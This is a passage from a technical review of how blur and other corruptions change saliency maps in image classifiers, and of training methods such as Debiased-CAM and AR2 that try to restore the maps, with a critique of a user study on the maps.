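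On ImageNette, as blur (σ) increased, classification performance fell and saliency maps became less similar to those for the clean images. At every blur level above σ = 8, the ordinary network had the lowest scores of the versions tested. With the same network design, both scores fell more steeply on NTCIR-12, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the harder task. They plot the correlations as curves, so the direction of the change is clearer than its exact size.

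The captioning result is harder to interpret because similarity was low for every network even at σ = 1, a blur that few people would notice in a photograph several hundred pixels wide. Such a slight blur removes little detail, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the cause. The sharp and blurred photographs may have received differently worded captions, in which case the two maps could explain different words. The low similarity is probably due more to the general instability of captioning maps than to blur.

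Similarity also varied by network. On NTCIR-12, it was lowest for VGG16, followed by Inception v3, ResNet50 and Xception. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks have more faithful maps. That conclusion rests mostly on VGG16, which had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest similarity. The other three networks performed about equally well at each blur level, but their similarity still differed noticeably. The comparison also isn't entirely even, because the researchers retrained the last two layers of VGG16 but a whole block of ResNet50 and Xception.

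### Fine-tuning repairs the label more than the map

In the 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues, fine-tuning on blurred photographs recovered most of the accuracy VGG-16 had lost to blur. On NTCIR-12, however, it raised the similarity between saliency maps for blurred and clean images by less than 44% relative to the ordinary network. A correlation of 0.30, for example, would have risen to 0.43 at most.

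Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning objective, which depends only on whether the network predicts the right label, not on whether it uses the same evidence as it did on sharp photographs. If a blurred riverbank predicts "fish" as well as a blurred fish does, the network can learn to use either.

For the ordinary network, both maps come from the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the blur. But Zhang and colleagues compare the fine-tuned network's map for the blurred photograph with the ordinary network's map for the sharp one, so a difference could also come from the retraining. Even two ordinary networks from separate training runs can have different maps for the same photograph.

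Their experiment with colour suggests that this matters. A network they fine-tuned on photographs with shifted colours performed about as well as the ordinary network, but its clean-map similarity was lower. They interpreted the lower similarity as damage to the explanations, but the retrained network may equally have relied on slightly different features, which its maps correctly reflected.

A better test of stability would compare the fine-tuned network's map for a blurred photograph with its own map for the sharp version. The under-44% figure doesn't measure this. Zhang and colleagues care most about whether fine-tuning on blur recovers the original network's map, and the figure shows that it doesn't.

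### The "Fish" photograph

The man-and-fish photograph gives an example of low correlation. As σ increases, the saliency maps of both the ordinary and the fine-tuned network drift to the man or the background. At σ = 32, the ordinary network's label changes to "dog", while the fine-tuned network still labels the image correctly even though its map is in the wrong place. Training on blur therefore doesn't guarantee that the map stays on the object when the label is correct.

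The man may be relevant to the prediction. The fish in ImageNette are all tench, and many ImageNet photographs of tench show an angler holding up the catch. The other nine classes include churches, petrol pumps and golf balls, so a person outdoors holding something large is decent evidence for "fish". When blur has erased the scales and fins, a network could rely on the angler, and a saliency map that highlights him would then be faithful, even if it looks odd to the user. Hiding the man and the fish in turn, and measuring how much each change lowers the probability of "fish", would help show whether the network relies on him.

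Part of the shift may also come from Grad-CAM itself, because Zhang and colleagues use the class probability instead of the raw score. In a network that averages each final feature map and then adds up the weighted averages, the Grad-CAM weight of channel k for class c is then proportional to

p_c · (w_ck − Σ over j of p_j · w_jk),

where p_j is the probability of class j and w_jk is the network's own weight from channel k to that class. The bracket compares the channel's support for "fish" with its average support for all the classes, and the classes that currently look likely count most in that average. If blur changes which class is the main rival, it changes the map, even if the features stay the same.

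As a made-up example, suppose a channel responds to people and has network weights of 0.3 for "fish", 0.5 for "golf ball" and 0.1 for "dog".

| | Fish | Golf ball | Dog | Average support | Bracket for "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Blurred photograph | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.22 | +0.08 |

On the sharp photograph, the man counts slightly against "fish" because people are even better evidence for the competing class, "golf ball", so his part of the map is dark. On the blurred photograph, the competing class is "dog", so the man counts in favour of "fish" and his part of the map is bright. With the raw score, the channel's weight would be 0.3 for both photographs. The published maps don't show how much this effect contributed to the real case, but a study that used raw scores would avoid the question.

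One photograph can't show how often maps move, especially one that illustrates the paper's main point. The ten ImageNette photographs that Zhang and colleagues later used to test people's reactions can't show this either, because the team deliberately picked photographs whose maps had visibly shifted to irrelevant places under strong blur.

### Colour, darkness and noise

Blur changed the maps more than an orange or blue tint did. Zhang and colleagues tinted NTCIR-12 images to imitate a camera with a badly set white balance, multiplying the red, green and blue values of every pixel by fixed factors. Orange tints made the maps less similar to those of the clean images than blue tints did, probably because the orange settings changed the pixel values more.

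Both tints also did less harm to the network's performance, so the difference in the maps may come from the strength of the changes the researchers chose. Testing whether blur is especially bad for saliency maps would require comparing the maps for a tint and a blur that lower performance by the same amount. The maps would plausibly still differ, because a tint leaves every edge and texture in place while blur removes the fine ones.

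They also mixed daytime and night-time photographs of the same outdoor scenes, and similarity fell as the pictures got darker. In smaller pilot tests, snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately, noise and JPEG compression changed them a little, and brightness and contrast hardly changed them. They expected defocus, motion, zoom and glass blur to have slightly stronger effects than Gaussian blur but didn't measure them.

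*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of networks that detect malaria in images of blood cells, found the opposite pattern for noise and blur. Its Grad-CAM maps for an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, stayed comparatively stable under severe blur, while severe noise moved their bright regions a long way. The strengths of the blur and noise probably differed between the two studies, as they did in the conflicting accuracy results for CLIP. The subject of the images may also matter, because an image of a single cell has little background for the bright regions to move into, and a dark parasite may remain visible as a blob after blur removes its fine detail.

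### Real blur, and networks that adapt to it

*XAI-guided Insulator Anomaly Detection for Imbalanced Datasets* (2024) studied photographs that were already out of focus, which, unlike artificially blurred ones, have no sharp originals for comparison. The paper describes a system that detects damage to power line insulators. On blurry photographs, the system's heatmaps were scattered and missed the relevant regions. The paper suggests that the network may have been picking up irrelevant patterns even when it classified the photographs correctly, and recommends marking or excluding photographs that fail a sharpness test.

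That is sensible advice for an inspection company, which can often retake the photograph. But the evidence behind it tells us less about blur than a comparison of sharp and blurred copies of the same photograph would, because the blurry photographs may also differ from the sharp ones in distance, lighting or type of damage.

How a network adapts to blur can also affect its saliency maps. *Family Matters* (2025) studies networks that keep adjusting to a stream of unlabelled, corrupted images. The method hides part of the image during each adjustment, and the paper compares ways of hiding it. Its example Grad-CAM maps cover defocus blur and Gaussian noise. When the method hid whole patches, the maps stayed tightly on the object even under severe corruption. When it hid scattered pixels, bright spots drifted onto the background. When it hid coarse patterns, or patterns of every size, the maps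 showed a rough outline of the object but also put a lot of weight outside it.

In these examples, methods with lower error rates generally produced tighter maps. The pictures were chosen for a figure and have no similarity scores, but they show that a map can stay on the object even when the photograph is badly blurred.

### Moving away or spreading out

The correlation between two saliency maps can fall by a similar amount whether the map has moved to the background or only spread around the object. Suppose all the weight in a 4 × 4 map lies in one cell, on the object. If half of that weight moves to a distant cell in the background, the Pearson correlation with the original map is 0.68. If the weight instead spreads to the four adjacent cells, each half as bright as the centre, the correlation is 0.70. The correlations are almost the same, although a user would see a second bright spot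 in the first map and only a soft halo in the second.

The averages from Zhang and colleagues could therefore describe either change or a mixture. Their example maps fail in several ways. The map for "fish" moved to the man. People who rated the maps described one for a golf ball as shrinking to a narrow vertical streak and another as completely black. Grad-CAM produces a black map when the weighted sum is negative everywhere. Such a map has no variation, so its Pearson correlation is undefined, and a researcher has to decide how to count it.

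Measuring object localisation would help distinguish saliency weight that moves elsewhere from weight that only spreads into a halo, because weight that spreads within the object's outline still counts as being on the object. The rating in the traffic-sign collection *Synset Signset Germany*, which fell as motion blur increased, comes closest to measuring this. But traffic signs are small, so even weight that spreads only slightly will land outside them, whereas a large dog would leave more room for spreading. No study seems to have measured object localisation under uniform blur on several collections, with exact outlines and objects of different sizes.

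The evidence that blur makes networks rely more on the background specifically is also indirect, because Joshi and colleagues compared object and scene features without computing saliency maps.

### How much depends on the saliency method

*Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (Tětková and Hansen, 2023) shows how much the choice of explanation method can matter for one network, although the experiment didn't include blur. Tětková and Hansen altered ImageNet photographs by changing their brightness, hue or saturation, or by rotating, shifting or scaling them. When they rotated, shifted or scaled a photograph, they did the same to its original saliency map so that it lined up with the new map before they compared the two.

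For each photograph, they plotted how the probability of the correct class and the Pearson correlation between the maps varied with the strength of the change. The score is the area under the correlation curve divided by the area under the probability curve. A score of 1 means the map is as stable as the prediction, while 0.5 means the correlation curve has half the area of the probability curve. They chose the range of each change so that the class probability fell by at least 10% on average at one end.

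The table shows some of the scores for a ResNet-50 on 391 photographs that it classified correctly before the change. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back layer by layer and divides it among the units that contributed to it. The LRP row is for the most stable of three versions.

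| Saliency method | Brightness | Saturation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The network and the photographs are the same in every row, so the differences come from the methods. A change in brightness appears to disrupt the explanation badly with gradient maps, but hardly at all with Guided Backprop.

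However, stability alone is a poor reason to choose Guided Backprop. When Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, Guided Backprop did poorly, while all three versions of LRP did well. They cite earlier work that found Guided Backprop partly redraws the input image and depends little on the network. Such a method should be stable when the brightness changes, because the edges stay where they are. Blur softens the edges, so its maps might change a lot even if the network still used the same object. The ranking in the table therefore may not hold for blurred images.

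Zhang and colleagues similarly expect strong blur to degrade maps from fine-grained methods, such as Integrated Gradients and LRP, more than Grad-CAM's, because the fine-grained maps resemble the output of edge detectors. This is plausible, but they tested only Grad-CAM.

Tětková and Hansen also compared a ResNet-50 trained on many kinds of altered images with one trained on only a few. The two networks' maps were about equally stable under changes in brightness. Tětková and Hansen compared each network's maps with that same network's maps for the unaltered photographs, so this result avoids the problem in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison. It makes their conclusion more believable, although it concerns brightness and not blur.

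The network's design matters as well as the method. Repetto and colleagues didn't test blur either. One of the changes they did test, a reduction in contrast, hardly affected accuracy on skin images, so few of the labels probably changed, which makes the maps easier to interpret. The table gives the average SSIM between the maps before and after the change.

| Network | Accuracy, before → after | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
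|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91% → 90% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet121 | 92% → 91% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| VGG16 | 91% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | 93% → 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

How much blur changed Grad-CAM's maps depended on the network. The maps barely changed for ResNet50 but changed substantially for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, even though ConvNeXt's accuracy was the same before and after blurring. SmoothGrad was less stable than Grad-CAM on the three older networks but more stable on ConvNeXt.

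SmoothGrad's scores also varied little between some corruptions that affected accuracy very differently. For ResNet50, the SSIM was 0.62 with reduced contrast, 0.61 with JPEG compression and 0.61 with speckle noise, while accuracy was 90%, 77% and 73% respectively. The scores varied almost as little for the other networks. Because SmoothGrad adds random noise, its maps can differ between two runs on the same photograph. If Repetto and colleagues used new random noise for each map, much of the measured change may come from that noise rather than the corruption. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of the same unaltered photograph would show how much the noise contributes.

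### Attention in vision transformers

In each layer of a vision transformer, every image patch takes in information from the other patches, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. These weights look like a ready-made saliency map. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, measured how blur changes them in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, the training images had ordinary Gaussian blur or noise and weren't designed to fool the network.

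They fine-tuned separate copies of the network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs blurred at σ = 1, 2 and 4, then tested them on 1,000 new photographs. Top-1 accuracy on blurred photographs was 64.9% before fine-tuning and 75.3% after fine-tuning at σ = 4. Accuracy on sharp photographs hardly changed. Training on blur didn't help with noise, and training on noise didn't help with blur.

Entropy measures how widely each patch spreads its attention. Averaged over all the patches in a layer, the difference in entropy between the sharp and the blurred photograph was negative in the early layers and positive in later ones, where it was largest for the network without fine-tuning.

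Gao and colleagues interpret the sign of this difference in two incompatible ways. They first say that negative values in the early layers mean more concentrated attention on the blurred photograph, which is true if the difference is blurred minus sharp. They then say that the original network's high values mean lower entropy on the blurred photograph, which is true only if the difference is sharp minus blurred. Their conclusion that fine-tuning may help the network focus on specific patches fits blurred minus sharp. With that definition, blur makes attention more concentrated early in the network and more spread out later, and fine-tuning reduces the later spread. They probably meant blurred minus sharp, but the direction needs checking against their data.

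Even with the direction settled, attention couldn't replace a saliency map here. The weights show where a patch gets information from within one layer, but not whether that information raised the score for "fish" or for "dog", or whether later layers used it. The average also includes attention from patches of empty background, and the entropy wouldn't change if attention moved from a fish to a man but stayed equally spread out.

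They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the transformer's internal responses as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. They used it to compare the active features for sharp and blurred copies of a photograph. Fine-tuning had improved the labels, but the two copies' features were only about as similar as they had been in the original network. If the same holds for convolutional networks, it would help to explain why the maps in the study by Zhang and colleagues didn't return to their old positions. However, Vasiljevic and colleagues saw late features converge after fine-tuning VGG-16, so the explanation may not apply to every network.

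### When the label stays right

The table puts the studies side by side. Only the first six rows involve blur and saliency maps together.

| Study | Images | Network | Method | Blur | Accuracy | Change in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNette | Inception v3 | Grad-CAM | Gaussian, σ up to 32 | Fell with σ | Similarity fell with σ |
| Zhang and colleagues | NTCIR-12 | Inception v3 and three others | Grad-CAM | Gaussian | Fell steeply for the ordinary network | Similarity fell steeply; fine-tuning raised it by under 44% |
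| Zhang and colleagues | COCO | Inception v3 with a language network | Grad-CAM | Gaussian, from σ = 1 | Poor captions at every σ | Low similarity even at σ = 1 |
| *XAI-guided Insulator Anomaly Detection for Imbalanced Datasets* | Insulators | Damage classifier | Heatmaps | Real | Varied with sharpness | Scattered, poorly placed |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Blood cells | EfficientNet | Grad-CAM | Mild and severe | – | Comparatively small |
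| *Family Matters* | Corrupted photographs | Adapting networks | Grad-CAM | Defocus | Varied with the adaptation method | From tight on the object to leaking into the background |
| Gao and colleagues | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | None; attention only | Gaussian, σ = 1, 2, 4 | 64.9%, or 75.3% after fine-tuning | Not measured |
| Tětková and Hansen | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Eight methods | None | Class probability fell by at least 10% | Stability from 0.12 to 1.05 of the prediction's |
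| Repetto and colleagues | Skin | ResNet50, ConvNeXt and others | Ten methods | None | Almost unchanged by lower contrast | Grad-CAM SSIM of 0.92 for ResNet50, 0.60 for ConvNeXt |

None of the blur studies reports the average change in saliency maps for only those images whose predicted label stayed the same after blurring. Zhang and colleagues' averages also include photographs whose label changed, and the number of these grows with σ. Some of the fall in similarity could therefore come from photographs the network no longer recognised.

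Those photographs probably don't account for all of it. The "Fish" photograph kept its label while its map moved, and Tětková and Hansen found that most methods' maps changed faster than the class probability under other everyday changes. Maps probably shift on many correctly labelled blurred photographs, at least with Grad-CAM on older convolutional networks. Sorting the existing pairs of maps by whether the label changed would be a fairly simple way to find out whether "many" means a tenth of them or most of them.

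## Training models to keep their explanations, and how people judge the result

Fine-tuning on blurred photographs trains a network only to predict the right label, so its saliency maps can still highlight the wrong areas. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) trained the network on the map as well as the label in *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks*. They developed this method, Debiased-CAM, further in their 2022 paper and tested how people judge the maps.

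### The sharp photograph's map as the target

Debiased-CAM uses two networks. The first is an ordinary classifier trained on sharp photographs. It processes a sharp photograph, for example of a fish, and Grad-CAM computes the map for the correct class, which serves as the target. The second network receives only the blurred copy, predicts a label and produces its own Grad-CAM map. Training adjusts the second network's weights to bring its label closer to the correct one and its map closer to the target. Nobody has to mark the fish by hand, because the first network supplies the target.

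After training, the second network works without the sharp photograph or the first network. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this to protect privacy. The owner of a private collection could train the first network, then train the second on blurred copies, labels and maps, so that it never receives a sharp photograph.

Training minimises a loss, a number that gets larger as the network does worse:

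L = L_y + ω_M · L_M + ω_b · L_b.

L_y is the cross-entropy for the label, the only term in ordinary fine-tuning. L_M is the difference between the blurred photograph's map and the clean map. L_b is the error in a third task, estimating how strongly the photograph is blurred. The factors ω_M and ω_b set how much the map and the blur estimate count relative to the label.

Suppose two versions of a network both give a blurred photograph a "fish" probability of 0.9, so L_y is 0.105 for each. In the 2 × 2 example, the rescaled clean map is 1 for the fish and 0.25 for the water. Version A's map has 1 for the fish and 0.3 for the water, while version B's has 0.3 and 1. If L_M is the average squared difference over the four cells and ω_M is 1, the map term adds less than 0.001 to A's loss and 0.263 to B's. Without the map term, both versions would have the same loss.

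### Making Grad-CAM trainable

For each weight w, the training algorithm calculates how a slight change in w would change the loss, then moves w in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if the algorithm can trace the calculation from the weights to the loss. Programs normally compute Grad-CAM as a separate step after the prediction, so the training algorithm treats the finished map as a set of fixed numbers. The gradient of the map term, ∂L_M/∂w, is then zero, so the term adds to the loss without changing any weight.

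Zhang and colleagues solve this by building the steps of Grad-CAM into the network as extra layers, which output the map as a second prediction. A second input selects the class to explain. The extra layers have no weights of their own, so they can't learn to produce better-looking maps. Training can only change the earlier layers, which supply the activations and gradients for the map.

They also tested a version without the separate map task. They describe this version's map loss as non-differentiable, yet report that the version improved both labels and maps, though by less than the one with the map task. This is puzzling, because if the gradient of the map term were zero, training this version would be the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Any advantage over fine-tuning would then have to come from chance or from a part of the set-up that the equations leave out.

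### One blur level or many

The simplest version of the method trains a separate network for each value of σ. The multi-level version blurs every training photograph with a random σ between zero and a maximum, and also trains the network to estimate the blur.

| Network | Blur in the training photographs | Terms in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Label |
| Fine-tuned, single-level | One σ | Label |
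| Fine-tuned, multi-level | Random σ | Label |
| Debiased, single-level | One σ | Label and map |
| Debiased, multi-level | Random σ | Label, map and blur level |

On ImageNette, the multi-level version did almost as well as single-level networks at the blur strength they had trained on, and better at other strengths. It also estimated the blur strength, σ, accurately. But every multi-level debiased network includes the blur-level term, so the comparison can't show whether estimating the blur helped or whether training on varied blur was enough.

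### Gains over fine-tuning

On ImageNette, fine-tuning only slightly improved the ordinary network's labels and the similarity of its maps to the clean maps. The single-level debiased network improved the labels by up to 2.33 times as much and the map similarity by up to 6.03 times as much. These ratios can be high just because fine-tuning did so little. For example, if fine-tuning had raised the correlation with the clean map from 0.40 to 0.44, a gain 6.03 times as large would have raised it to 0.64.

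For NTCIR-12, the wearable-camera photographs, fine-tuning raised similarity by less than 44% over the ordinary network, while Debiased-CAM raised it by up to 229%. A 229% rise multiplies the original value by 3.29, and a correlation can't exceed 1, so the ordinary network's correlation must have been 0.30 or lower where the gain was largest. The largest gain therefore came at a blur level where the ordinary network's maps had little in common with the clean ones. The gain of up to 224% for COCO captions also started from a low value.

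Clean-map similarity is also Debiased-CAM's training objective. A high score on new photographs therefore shows that the training worked and that the network didn't just memorise the maps, but not that the clean map was the right target.

The labels improved along with the maps, so users don't have to give up accuracy to get the original maps back. This is probably because the clean map shows the network where to find the object, which it can't learn from the label alone. The map would help in this way even if it were a poor explanation, and a hand-drawn outline of the fish might work just as well.

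In the 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues report that every network's maps were more similar to the clean maps when the network was more confident in its prediction. A low class probability on a blurred photograph is therefore a reason to doubt the map as well as the label.

### AR2: matching maps to improve accuracy

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, a different team, match maps mainly to make labels more accurate. They start with a trained network, keep one copy frozen as a reference, and retrain another. Their maps are class activation maps, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. For a network that averages its final feature maps f_k, the map for class c is

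M_c(i, j) = Σ over k of w_ck · f_k(i, j),

where w_ck is the network's own weight from channel k to class c. The formula contains no gradient, so AR2 doesn't need Debiased-CAM's extra layers.

The first stage of training minimises

L_CAM = Σ over c of [ MSE(M_c(x), R_c(x)) + α · MSE(M_c(x′), R_c(x)) ],

where x is the clean image, x′ is its corrupted copy, R_c(x) is the frozen network's map for the clean image, and MSE is the average squared difference. The first part keeps the clean image's map where it was, and the second moves the corrupted image's map towards it. The sum covers the most probable classes for either copy, three from each on the CIFAR collections and five from each on ImageNet. This stage changes only the convolutional layers. In the second stage, ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted images restores accuracy. The two stages alternate, for 30 rounds on CIFAR and 10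 on ImageNet.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao found that matching the retrained network's two maps to each other worked less well than matching both to the frozen reference. This may be because two changing maps can match while highlighting the wrong place.

The table shows corruption errors for the four blurs, where lower is better. The two collections shouldn't be compared with each other.

| Collection | Training | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
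|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 64.6 | 179.9 | 74.2 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Fine-tuning only | 55.3 | 148.5 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | AugMix | 29.1 | 72.3 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | AR2 | 27.6 | 46.1 | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary | 74.9 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-C | AugMix | 63.4 | 78.7 | 58.9 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet-C | AR2 | 71.5 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 44.4 |

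AR2 has lower errors than AugMix on every ImageNet-C blur except defocus. Zhang, Wang and Zhao write that AugMix is ahead on three noise-based corruptions, but one of the three in their table is defocus blur. AR2 raises ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus from about 39% to 41%, and AugMix raises it to 48%. On zoom blur, AR2 reaches about 65%, compared with 36% for ordinary training.

The comparison with AugMix is uneven. AR2 trains a separate network on each corruption at severity 3, then tests it on the same corruption at all five severities, so its average score comes from 15 networks. AugMix is a single network that, as Hendrycks and Dietterich ask, never trained on the benchmark's corruptions. AR2's training on defocus blur makes its weak defocus result more surprising, since fine-tuning alone recovered most of the accuracy that VGG-16 had lost to milder disc blurs.

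AR2's specialised networks rarely do much worse on other corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, errors rose in only 7 of 210 combinations of a network and a corruption it hadn't trained on. On ImageNet-C, they rose in 72 of 210, by an average of 0.84 points. The network trained on defocus had a 24.2% error rate on sharp ImageNet photographs, up from 23.9%.

The fine-tuning results for CIFAR-10-C suggest that matching the maps matters a lot. On glass blur, fine-tuning alone lowers the corruption error from 179.9 to 148.5, while the full method, AR2, lowers it to 46.1. However, AR2 runs one map-matching step for every fine-tuning step, so unless the network trained with fine-tuning alone got extra steps, it had only half as much training. There is no comparison with fine-tuning alone for ImageNet.

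Matching maps might also improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to which parts of the photograph the network uses. In this type of network, a class's score is the average of its map over all positions, apart from a constant. If training compares the maps without rescaling them, a blurred photograph whose maps match those of the clean photograph also gets the same scores for the likely classes. Comparing this network with one trained to match only the scores would show how much matching the positions adds to accuracy.

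Zhang, Wang and Zhao show eight groups of example maps in which the repaired network still focuses on the object. They don't measure map similarity over a test set, so their evidence for AR2 is stronger on accuracy than on explanations.

### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to stabilise maps without giving the network a target map. They combined adversarial training with a small blur inside the network. After the first block of layers, a 3 × 3 kernel smooths each feature map, a further layer mixes the channels, and the network adds the result to the original features. They tested stability by adding Gaussian noise to the photographs but didn't test blurred ones, so the effect of this training on maps for blurred photographs is unknown.

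They justify the method with a formula for a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where w is the layer's weights and H is a smooth function. Its plain gradient map φ satisfies

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

The second derivative H″ measures how sharply the function bends. If it bends little, a small change in the photograph can change the saliency map only slightly. This doesn't guarantee much for strong blur, which changes the pixels a lot, and real networks have many layers.

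In tests with noise, adversarial training made gradient maps more similar to those for the clean images, and smoothing made them more similar still. A second measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores, so lower is better. On ImageNette, it was 2.74 for ordinary training, 2.88 for adversarial training and 2.77 for adversarial training with smoothing, so smoothing reversed most of the increase.

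Even that small gain could be due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues' formula for the width of their Gaussian kernel gives a σ of about 34 for a 224-pixel image. A kernel this wide, cut off at 3 × 3, has practically equal weights, so it is almost a box kernel. Yet an actual box kernel scored 2.52 in a separate test. Two almost identical filters therefore differed by 0.25, more than twice the gain from smoothing.

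Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels in steps and filling the gaps with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels. Higher scores mean more faithful maps. On ImageNette, switching from ordinary training to the full method raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19 for plain gradients and from 0.33 to 0.38 for Integrated Gradients. But accuracy on unaltered ImageNette photographs fell from 96.3% to 66.6%, which is too large a loss for most uses.

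### Whether a trained map still explains the network

If training moves the bright region from the man back to the fish, the network may now rely on the fish. Or it may still rely on the man, in which case the map would look better but hide a real problem.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to trust the new maps. The layers that produce the map have no trainable weights, so the map is still computed from the network's activations and gradients by the usual formula. The predicted labels also became more accurate as the maps did, which suggests that the highlighted regions are relevant to the task.

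The first reason rules out a separate part of the network that only learns to produce plausible heatmaps. But the network could still produce a misleading map from its own activations. Each cell of the final feature map can depend on a large part of the photograph, often nearly all of it in a deep network, so earlier layers could detect the angler and pass this evidence to the cell where the fish is. Grad-CAM would then mark the fish, although hiding the angler would still lower the score. The map term in the loss can't distinguish this from real reliance on the fish.

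More accurate labels don't prove that the maps show what the network uses either, because accuracy is averaged over all the photographs. The network might use the fish in most photographs and the angler in the rest, while its maps mark the fish every time. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient-based explanations could be manipulated without changing the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could make an unfair model look fair by using debiasing to retrain its explanations.

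The clean map may also be wrong. If the ordinary network relies on the angler in sharp photographs of tench, its map will highlight him, and Debiased-CAM will teach the second network to highlight him too. Zhang and colleagues assume that maps for sharp photographs are reliable, but say that people should check them, perhaps with an interface for rating them quickly.

Even an accurate clean map can be a poor target for a blurred photograph. Once blur removes the scales, the best remaining evidence may be somewhere else, and forcing the network back to the fish could make it less accurate. The improved labels suggest this isn't a common problem in these experiments.

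A removal test would address the main doubt, which is whether the debiased map is faithful. If it is, hiding the fish should affect the network's prediction more than hiding the man. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhang, Wang and Zhao report such a test. For now, a debiased map is better evidence of where the object is than of why the network chose the label.

### Do the maps match what people would select?

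Zhang and colleagues recruited 36 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 32 passed a screening quiz. Each participant judged the same ten ImageNette photographs, one from each class. They first saw the sharp photograph with its label and selected the most important parts on a 5 × 5 grid. On the next page, they saw the photograph either sharp or blurred with σ = 16 or σ = 32. The clean map, the ordinary network's map and the multi-level debiased network's map appeared beside it in random order. Participants rated how well each map represented the label on a scale from 1 to 10.

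Participants selected cells before seeing the maps, so they couldn't copy them. The researchers averaged each map over the same 25 cells and calculated its Pearson correlation with the selected cells. The table shows the results for blurred photographs.

| Map | Agreement with people's selections, as a share of the clean map's | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 7.83 |
| Debiased | 69–79% | 6.00–7.21 |
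| Ordinary | 21–44% | 3.05–4.98 |

The percentages are relative to the clean map's correlation with the selections. If that correlation were 0.60, the debiased map's would be between 0.42 and 0.47, and the ordinary map's between 0.13 and 0.26.

These differences are probably larger than usual, because the researchers picked photographs whose ordinary maps shifted visibly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary maps in this selection were slightly less similar to the clean maps than those in the full test. The experiment still shows that people notice such shifts and prefer maps without them.

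In their comments, participants judged whether a map covered the labelled object and its parts, avoided other objects, and had the right size and shape. One preferred the clean map of a French horn because it included the mouthpiece and the opening of the horn. Another noticed that the debiased map gave less weight to one of the crosses on a church roof, even though the photograph was sharp. Participants could not know what the network had used, so they were judging how well each map matched the object.

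### Liking a map and catching a mistake

The second experiment tested whether the maps help people label blurred photographs. Of 191 new participants, 162 passed the screening. The researchers excluded seven of these for mislabelling more than 60% of the sharp photographs they saw. The other 155 judged seven photographs each, which gave 1,085 trials. In each trial, the participant saw a photograph at one of the three blur levels, the system's label and a single map. They divided 100% probability among the ten classes and "others", and rated the map. They then saw the sharp photograph and rated the map again.

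| Blur of σ = 16 | Ordinary map | Debiased map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 81.8% | 90.5% |
| Probability given to the correct label | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| How well the map represents the label (1 to 10) | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 |

The debiased map roughly halved the share of wrong labels, from 18.2% to 9.5%. But with about 120 trials per condition, that is a drop of only about 11 mistakes, from 22 to 11. The overall effect of map type on correct labelling had a p-value of 0.043, which isn't significant at the 0.001 threshold Zhang and colleagues set for their many comparisons. The effect on helpfulness ratings was significant, with a p-value below 0.0001.

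At σ = 32, about 80% of labels were correct overall, with no clear difference between the types of map, but participants still rated the debiased map as more helpful (0.60 compared with −0.49). On sharp photographs, 99% of labels were correct, so the maps could hardly improve accuracy.

The experiment also couldn't test whether maps help people catch errors, because the label shown was always correct. The researchers told participants that it might be wrong, but anyone who agreed every time would have had a perfect score. A map that makes people more likely to accept any label would look helpful in this test.

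Suppose half of the labels in a test are wrong, and people shown the ordinary map accept 82% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. They make the right decision 76% of the time. If a more convincing map raises these acceptance rates to 90% and 45%, they make the right decision only 72.5% of the time. An experiment with only correct labels would show the increase from 82% to 90% but not the drop in correct decisions overall.

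A test with wrong labels would also need maps for the wrong classes, but Debiased-CAM trains only on maps for the correct class. If a blurred fish were labeled "dog", Debiased-CAM might still highlight the fish, which could make the wrong label look justified. AR2 matches maps for several likely classes, so it may be less prone to this problem, but nobody has tested either method with wrong labels.

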